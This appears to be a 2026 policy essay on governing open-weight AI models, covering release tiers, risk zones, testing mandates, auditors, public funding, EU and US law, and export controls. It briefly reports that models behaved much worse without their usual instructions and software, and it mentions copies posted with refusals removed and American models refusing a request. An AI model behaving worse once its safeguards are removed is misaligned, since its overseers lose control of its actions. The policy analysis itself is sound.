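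OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models for as long as the companies offer those models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent restriction with Zhipu's temporary one. It also reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after Zhipu's announcement that open models nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Zhipu had already addressed this kind of worry, writing that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It accepted that it could not control what people did with the weights.

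The permanent restriction fails defenders whom no trusted-access programme admits, while the two-week delay fails companies that take months to install updates.

### Letting test results decide what to publish

Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release. They want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Two proposals from 2026 describe in more detail how this might work.

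Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have an independent body sort models into three tiers.

| Tier | Intended users | Conditions of access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Open to anyone, even anonymously | Published |
| Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises | Published or restricted, depending on capability |
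| Frontier | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | Identity checks, full records and the power to revoke access | Not publicly downloadable |

The body would judge a model on its capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences could be in its field, its intended use, and its safety record. It would then assign the model to the highest tier that any of these criteria indicates. A model for running a power grid would go into the frontier tier even if its general ability were modest.

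This scheme is designed to limit misuse, but it could make dependence worse. A power company is one of the users that most need a model nobody can switch off, yet it could not download one unless its access agreement included a private copy.

Private copies are a compromise between hosted access and publication. The developer gives the weights to approved organisations, which can keep using them during an outage, but any holder might leak them. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 holders and 39% with 50. A developer could reasonably trust a few national computing centres with copies, but probably not every hospital and water company.

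The other proposal comes from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Zhipu wrote together and published in November. They ask developers to consider four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

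- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies whose safeguards someone has removed. The developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer releases the model in stages or limits access to approved users.
- **Red:** The risk is unacceptable. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

Tse and colleagues set a stricter limit on how dangerous a model can be if it is open than if it is closed. They want the developer to test the most dangerous version that an attacker could make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The limit can loosen as society's defences improve. For example, a model that is too dangerous to publish in April might be acceptable in December if people have fixed most of the flaws it can find.

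Tse and colleagues also propose scaling the amount of testing to an open model's capability relative to the best closed models. A more capable open model would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far behind would need only a simple evaluation. This keeps costs low for most developers, and makes the scrutiny an open model gets depend partly on the closed companies' progress. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and want developers to review their limits periodically.

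Their framework leaves the final decision to "a holistic judgment" by the developer, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, which is the problem Özcan and colleagues had described. For example, Tse and colleagues praise the staged release of GLM-5.3, but full publication belongs in the green zone, where even altered copies have to be acceptable. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had already concluded that the model significantly increased criminals' hacking ability, although they accepted that it could help defenders too.

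Zhipu has an interest in rules that its own releases would pass. The framework also leaves out the risk of people losing control of a model, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in give some reason to think it does. Its models behaved much worse without their usual instructions and software, which anyone with the weights can leave out.

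### Testing open and closed models alike

Voluntary frameworks do not constrain developers that ignore them. Dario Amodei's July proposal would make tests mandatory for both open and closed models. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) expands on the proposal and calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and that let the government block risky training.

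David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. Amodei's rules might also protect Anthropic from competitors.

On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a voluntary framework for testing models before release. It covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking ability and exempts American open-weight models, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a Chinese state news report. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. The government might still ask to test an open model later if its abilities increased sharply.

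The exemption for open models seems backwards at first, because a company can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. It is easier to defend when American open models are weaker than Chinese ones that anyone can already download, because releasing the American models then adds little to what attackers can do. That was generally true in August but became less true in the autumn, when Meta, Reflection and Amazon released stronger models.

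Companies can decline to take part, but 新华网 reports that some people in the industry think releasing a model without the government's review would be risky. The order against Fable 5 makes that concern understandable. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the scheme as a licensing system in practice. In October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models and have to rely on American testers.

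### How testing could make dependence worse

Sacks's objection is strongest if the leading closed companies design the tests. They could set a requirement that no open model can meet, such as requiring developers to be able to monitor every user and withdraw the model. A model that posed little danger would then fail because it is open, and customers would have to use closed providers. Many existing safety rules assume that the developer keeps this control, which is why Tse and colleagues wrote separate rules for open models.

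The price of testing also matters because it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. If a full set of tests cost $10 million, that would be 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on models, but 10% of a $100 million budget like the one Lambert described for Ai2. A law could avoid much of this problem by requiring a cheap initial test for most models and expensive tests only for those that show dangerous abilities.

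The leading companies also have knowledge and models that testers need. To measure how much danger a new open model adds, testers have to compare it with the best closed models, preferably with the filters off, and only the companies that own those models can arrange that. A regulator that relied on the companies' staff, tests and models might come to share their view of which risks matter.

A government can reduce this reliance by employing its own testers, publishing the pass criteria, and basing those criteria on what a model can do, regardless of who developed it. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, which shows that public testers can examine a foreign open model in time, at least when the developer cooperates. Regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to keep the companies from running the tests, but a weaker reason to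 have no tests.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September it announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

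The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company might choose differently if it knew how strict the standards would be, and an auditor can't plan the work properly until it knows what to check.

Under the accord, the company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest because the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for its assessments. Financial auditors have the same conflict, and the law addresses it partly by requiring them to follow common standards and holding them liable for bad work. An AI auditor under a voluntary accord may face less of this pressure.

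Even so, an auditor, like an embedded evaluator, could check how staff respond to warnings. Meta and Nvidia also publish weights, so auditors there could check how each company decides which models to release. But the accord doesn't cover Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek, whose open models American companies use most.

### Paying for open models with public or shared money

Audits and tests let outsiders check a provider, but they don't give anyone a second model to use. Governments or groups of companies could fund the development of one and publish its weights. People could then run it themselves, and releasing new versions would not depend on whether it was profitable.

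Public bodies have supported open models on a small scale. In 2022, researchers from the BigScience project trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus and its training code. Neither model was nearly as capable as the leading closed models. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia also committed $152 million in 2025 to open models from Ai2, a tiny fraction of what companies spend developing models.

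Hedlin proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars, which would come much closer to what the leading companies spend. The main objection is that taxpayers would pay for a model that attackers could use too. A government could limit this risk by funding models that are useful to hospitals or scientists but lack dangerous abilities, though this is harder for hacking than for biology.

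Companies could also share the cost. If the more than 270 signatories of the July open letter split the cost of a $1 billion model equally, each would pay about $3.7 million. But each signatory would have a reason to let the others pay, because it could download the finished model for free. The group could give its members early access to encourage them to contribute. Everyone else would still get the model, but they would have to wait, as they did for GLM-5.3.

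Companies with something else to sell have provided much of the money for open models. Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection by October and was reportedly discussing a larger role in the company (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). This investment helped pay for an American alternative to Chinese models, but that alternative relies partly on a chip company continuing to see open models as good for its business.

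A small hospital may benefit more from a place to run an existing model than from a new model. If a very large model costs $100,000 a day to run, as Lambert guesses, a public computing centre serving 500 hospitals would cost each of them $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. The hospitals would then depend on the centre, which might not have enough capacity if they all needed it during the same outage. But they could help decide how it was run, and its staff could not withdraw the model from anyone else who had a copy.

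### What American and European law requires

In October 2023, the White House ordered a report on open weights, which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published in 2024. According to Toh and Jain, the NTIA found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government learn to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. CAISI's tests of Chinese open models are close to the monitoring that the NTIA recommended, but they have not led to a general American rule on publishing weights.

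The European Union's AI Act regulates open models but partly exempts them. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free and open licence don't have to write the technical documentation that the Act requires of other developers. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A licence that restricts some users, as GLM-5.3's does, may not qualify for the exemption.

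The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even if the weights are public. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks. A company that adapts an open model might comply, but someone who anonymously posts a copy with the refusals removed almost certainly won't.

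The amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is

6 × the number of parameters active for each token × the number of tokens in the training text.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token. By this estimate, training such a model would reach 10²⁵ calculations after about 42 trillion tokens. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base model, so their initial training used the same amount of computing. Yet in Zhipu's own tests, later training raised the score on ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%. Later training also counts towards the limit, but a modest amount can add a lot of hacking ability. Toh and Jain suggest using computing power only as a first check and giving more weight to tests of dangerous abilities.

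Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These powers could affect a company that sells hosted access in Europe, but they are much less useful against a developer in Beijing that has already published its weights and does not need European customers.

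### American action against Chinese models

In 2026, the US government repeatedly considered acting against the companies behind the leading Chinese open models. One option was to add them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies can't export certain goods or technology without a licence. In June, a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

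Kimi K3 renewed the debate in July. Officials considered limiting government purchases and issuing security warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A few days later, the head of the White House science office accused Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table".

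In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the government seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. He argued against an outright ban because Chinese open models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and had just helped Hugging Face when American models refused.

According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had neither banned the models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced its own defences, which it said reduced by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that others could extract. Sacks suggested that defences like these made government action less urgent.

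Congress considered narrower rules on what the government may use. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software built on them. A Senate proposal for the defence budget would make the Pentagon stop using models from ten companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. It would also cover models that others had made from those companies' models by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Neither measure had become law when Zhou wrote.

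Such rules could also remove many American products, because most of the large American open models from early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. A defence contractor might have to give up its self-hosted fallback and rely on a closed provider again. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

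### Why a national rule cannot recall weights published abroad

A government can order companies in its own country to delete a model, but it has no authority over people elsewhere who hold copies, and it may not know who they are. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in one month. Even if only 1% of these produced a lasting copy and governments around the world deleted 99% of those copies, about 41 would be left, and anyone who had one could post the model again.

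Copies are also hard to recognise once people have changed them. The Hugging Face page listed 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and three that people had trained further, and these were only the ones whose makers had named the original. Tse and colleagues describe methods for tracing a model back to its original, including hidden marks in the weights, but say that a determined person can defeat them. Distillation may be even harder to prove, because the new model need not contain any of the old weights.

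The developer's own government can do more, but only before publication. In July, Uren cited reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. China could stop Zhipu from publishing its next model, but neither China nor the United States could recall GLM-5.3.

Controls like these would reduce the danger from future models, and might be the only effective way to do so. They would also affect the many American companies that rely on Chinese open models. Those companies could keep the versions they had, but the Chinese government would decide whether they got better ones.
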